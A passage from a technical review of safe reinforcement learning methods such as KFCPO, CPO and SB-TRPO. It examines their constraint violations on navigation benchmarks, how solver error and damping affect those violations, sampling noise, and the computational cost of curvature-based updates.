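Lim and Yoo trained each method for a million steps with three random seeds on four navigation tasks. They do not state the cost limit, but it was presumably 25, since they count a cost of 22.29 as safe and 28.05 as a violation.

| Task | KFCPO's cost | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.46 | Return 50.2% above TRPO-Lag; CPO earned more, at a cost of 28.05 |
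| CarGoal | 16.07 | Return 10.3% above CUP, whose cost was 22.29 |
| PointButton | Within the limit | All baselines exceeded the limit |
| CarButton | Within the limit | All baselines exceeded the limit |

The paper reports a return 10.3% to 50.2% higher "across environments" than the best baseline within the limit. Those two figures come from the two Goal tasks. The Button tasks have no such comparison because no baseline met the limit there. On PointGoal, P3O also met the limit, but the paper excludes it from the comparison because its learning was unstable.

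The short training may explain much of KFCPO's advantage on the Button tasks. Belouadah and colleagues trained for ten million steps, and on PointButton PPO-Lag reached a cost of 24.1 and CPO reached 25.0. At their 20,000 steps per epoch, a million steps would allow only 50 updates of a Lagrange multiplier. If the multiplier starts near zero and moves by about 0.035 per update, as the usual settings imply, it can reach only about 1.75. KFCPO's weight on the cost gradient doesn't have to build up this way. This is an advantage for a robot that must become safe quickly, but it comes from the blending rule rather than from curvature information.

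On CarButton, the trust-region methods still exceeded the cost limit after longer training. CPO had a cost of 33.3 after ten million steps and C-TRPO had a cost of 34.8, which makes it notable that KFCPO stayed within the limit. However, CSPO reached 23.4 on the same task using only gradients.

The experiment does not show whether K-FAC caused the gains, because KFCPO also changes the blending rule and adds the rollback, and Lim and Yoo report no ablation. Two differences from the baselines besides K-FAC could lower violations by themselves. First, the blending rule shifts toward safety at $\lambda b$, below the limit, whereas CPO aims for the limit. With a threshold of 20 and a limit of 25, overshooting by three violates the limit under CPO but not under KFCPO. Second, KFCPO limits the divergence to 0.005, half of CPO's usual 0.01, which alone reduces the last term in CPO's worst-case violation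 bound by about 29%.

A fair test of curvature's effect would replace K-FAC with conjugate gradients inside KFCPO and change nothing else. Running CPO with a limit of 20 and a divergence of 0.005 would also help. Without such runs, the results are good evidence that KFCPO as a whole works on small navigation tasks, but weak evidence about the effect of curvature.

### Whether solver error causes the violations

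Some of the solver error can be bounded. CPO usually runs the conjugate gradient method for 15 iterations and adds 0.1 to every eigenvalue of $F$ (damping) to keep the problem well conditioned. If the largest eigenvalue of $F$ is 10, the condition number is about 101, and the standard bound limits the remaining error to 10%. For the same eigenvalue, SB-TRPO's 50 iterations and damping of 0.02 give a bound of about 2%. If the largest eigenvalue is 100, CPO's bound is 77%, so Lim and Yoo's explanation is possible in principle.

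Damping can distort the step more than stopping the solve early does. In a direction where $F$ has an eigenvalue of 0.01, the exact inverse multiplies the gradient by 100. Damping of 0.1 reduces that factor to about 9, and damping of 0.02 reduces it to about 33. KFCPO, which uses K-FAC, also applies damping, so K-FAC does not avoid this distortion.

In the tests with a cost limit of 0, CPO had a lower average cost than SB-TRPO on six of the seven tasks, despite its cruder solver settings. This shows that the update rule can matter much more than the solver, but not that a crude solver is safer, because the two methods pursue different goals.

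Wagner and colleagues also compared SB-TRPO's predictions with the actual changes in the surrogates and the divergence. The linear model predicted the change in cost accurately. The quadratic model overestimated the divergence, perhaps partly because of damping, so the real steps were more cautious than intended. These results are reassuring about the local models, but the predictions and the check used the same sampled episodes, so the test could not detect sampling error or the effect of visiting new states.

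Sampling error is probably large. An epoch of 20,000 steps contains only 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. The tail costs of Tetteh and Fleming's CPO policy on their easiest task imply a standard deviation of at least 40 per episode, so the mean cost estimated from 20 episodes has a standard error of about 9. CPO exceeded the cost limit on PointGoal by about 2 in one paper and 3 in the other. Even a perfect inverse of $F$ would not show whether the policy is over the limit by 3 or under it by 6. Wagner and colleagues likewise attribute part of the remaining safety gap to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, which affect all the methods.

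An experiment on these tasks could test whether solver error causes the constraint violations. The PointGoal policy has the same dimensions as the 8,200-parameter example network, and a modern graphics processor can solve for its damped natural gradient directly in seconds. Researchers could run CPO with the direct solve, with 15 conjugate gradient iterations and with K-FAC, keeping the damping and number of episodes the same. If the violations were the same in all three cases, that would rule out solver error as the cause.

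### What the curvature costs in time

Belouadah and colleagues describe Fisher-based methods as computationally expensive, but on PointGoal, Wagner and colleagues timed Fisher-based methods with critics at 3 to 8 per epoch and first-order methods at 54 to 88. Most of that gap comes from the training settings. The first-order methods could make up to 40 passes over the data in minibatches of 64, or about 12,500 steps for each network. CPO trained each critic with about 1,560 steps and updated the policy once. C-TRPO, whose critic minibatches were twice as large as CPO's, took half as long.

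The SB-TRPO measurements give a better estimate of how long the curvature computation itself takes. An update took 0.26 without critics, including up to 100 products of $F$ with a vector, and 8.12 with them. The policy update, curvature included, accounted for about 3% of the total, so a learner that already trains critics would save almost no time by dropping $F$. Removing the critics is the more obvious way to save time, since the version without them reached a similar balance of reward and safety after a small adjustment to the safety bias.

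This advantage may disappear or even reverse on large networks. Each product with $F$ requires roughly as much arithmetic as a few gradients, so 100 products over the whole batch need more arithmetic than 40 passes of ordinary gradients. The products finish sooner here because a few large operations run efficiently in parallel, while overhead takes up much of the time when running thousands of tiny steps. On a large network, the arithmetic itself takes most of the time.

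K-FAC should become more attractive as networks grow, but Lim and Yoo did not have the hardware to test larger ones. They also give no timings. On the small networks, KFCPO could be slower than CPO because it computes two natural gradients per minibatch, while CPO computes two per epoch.
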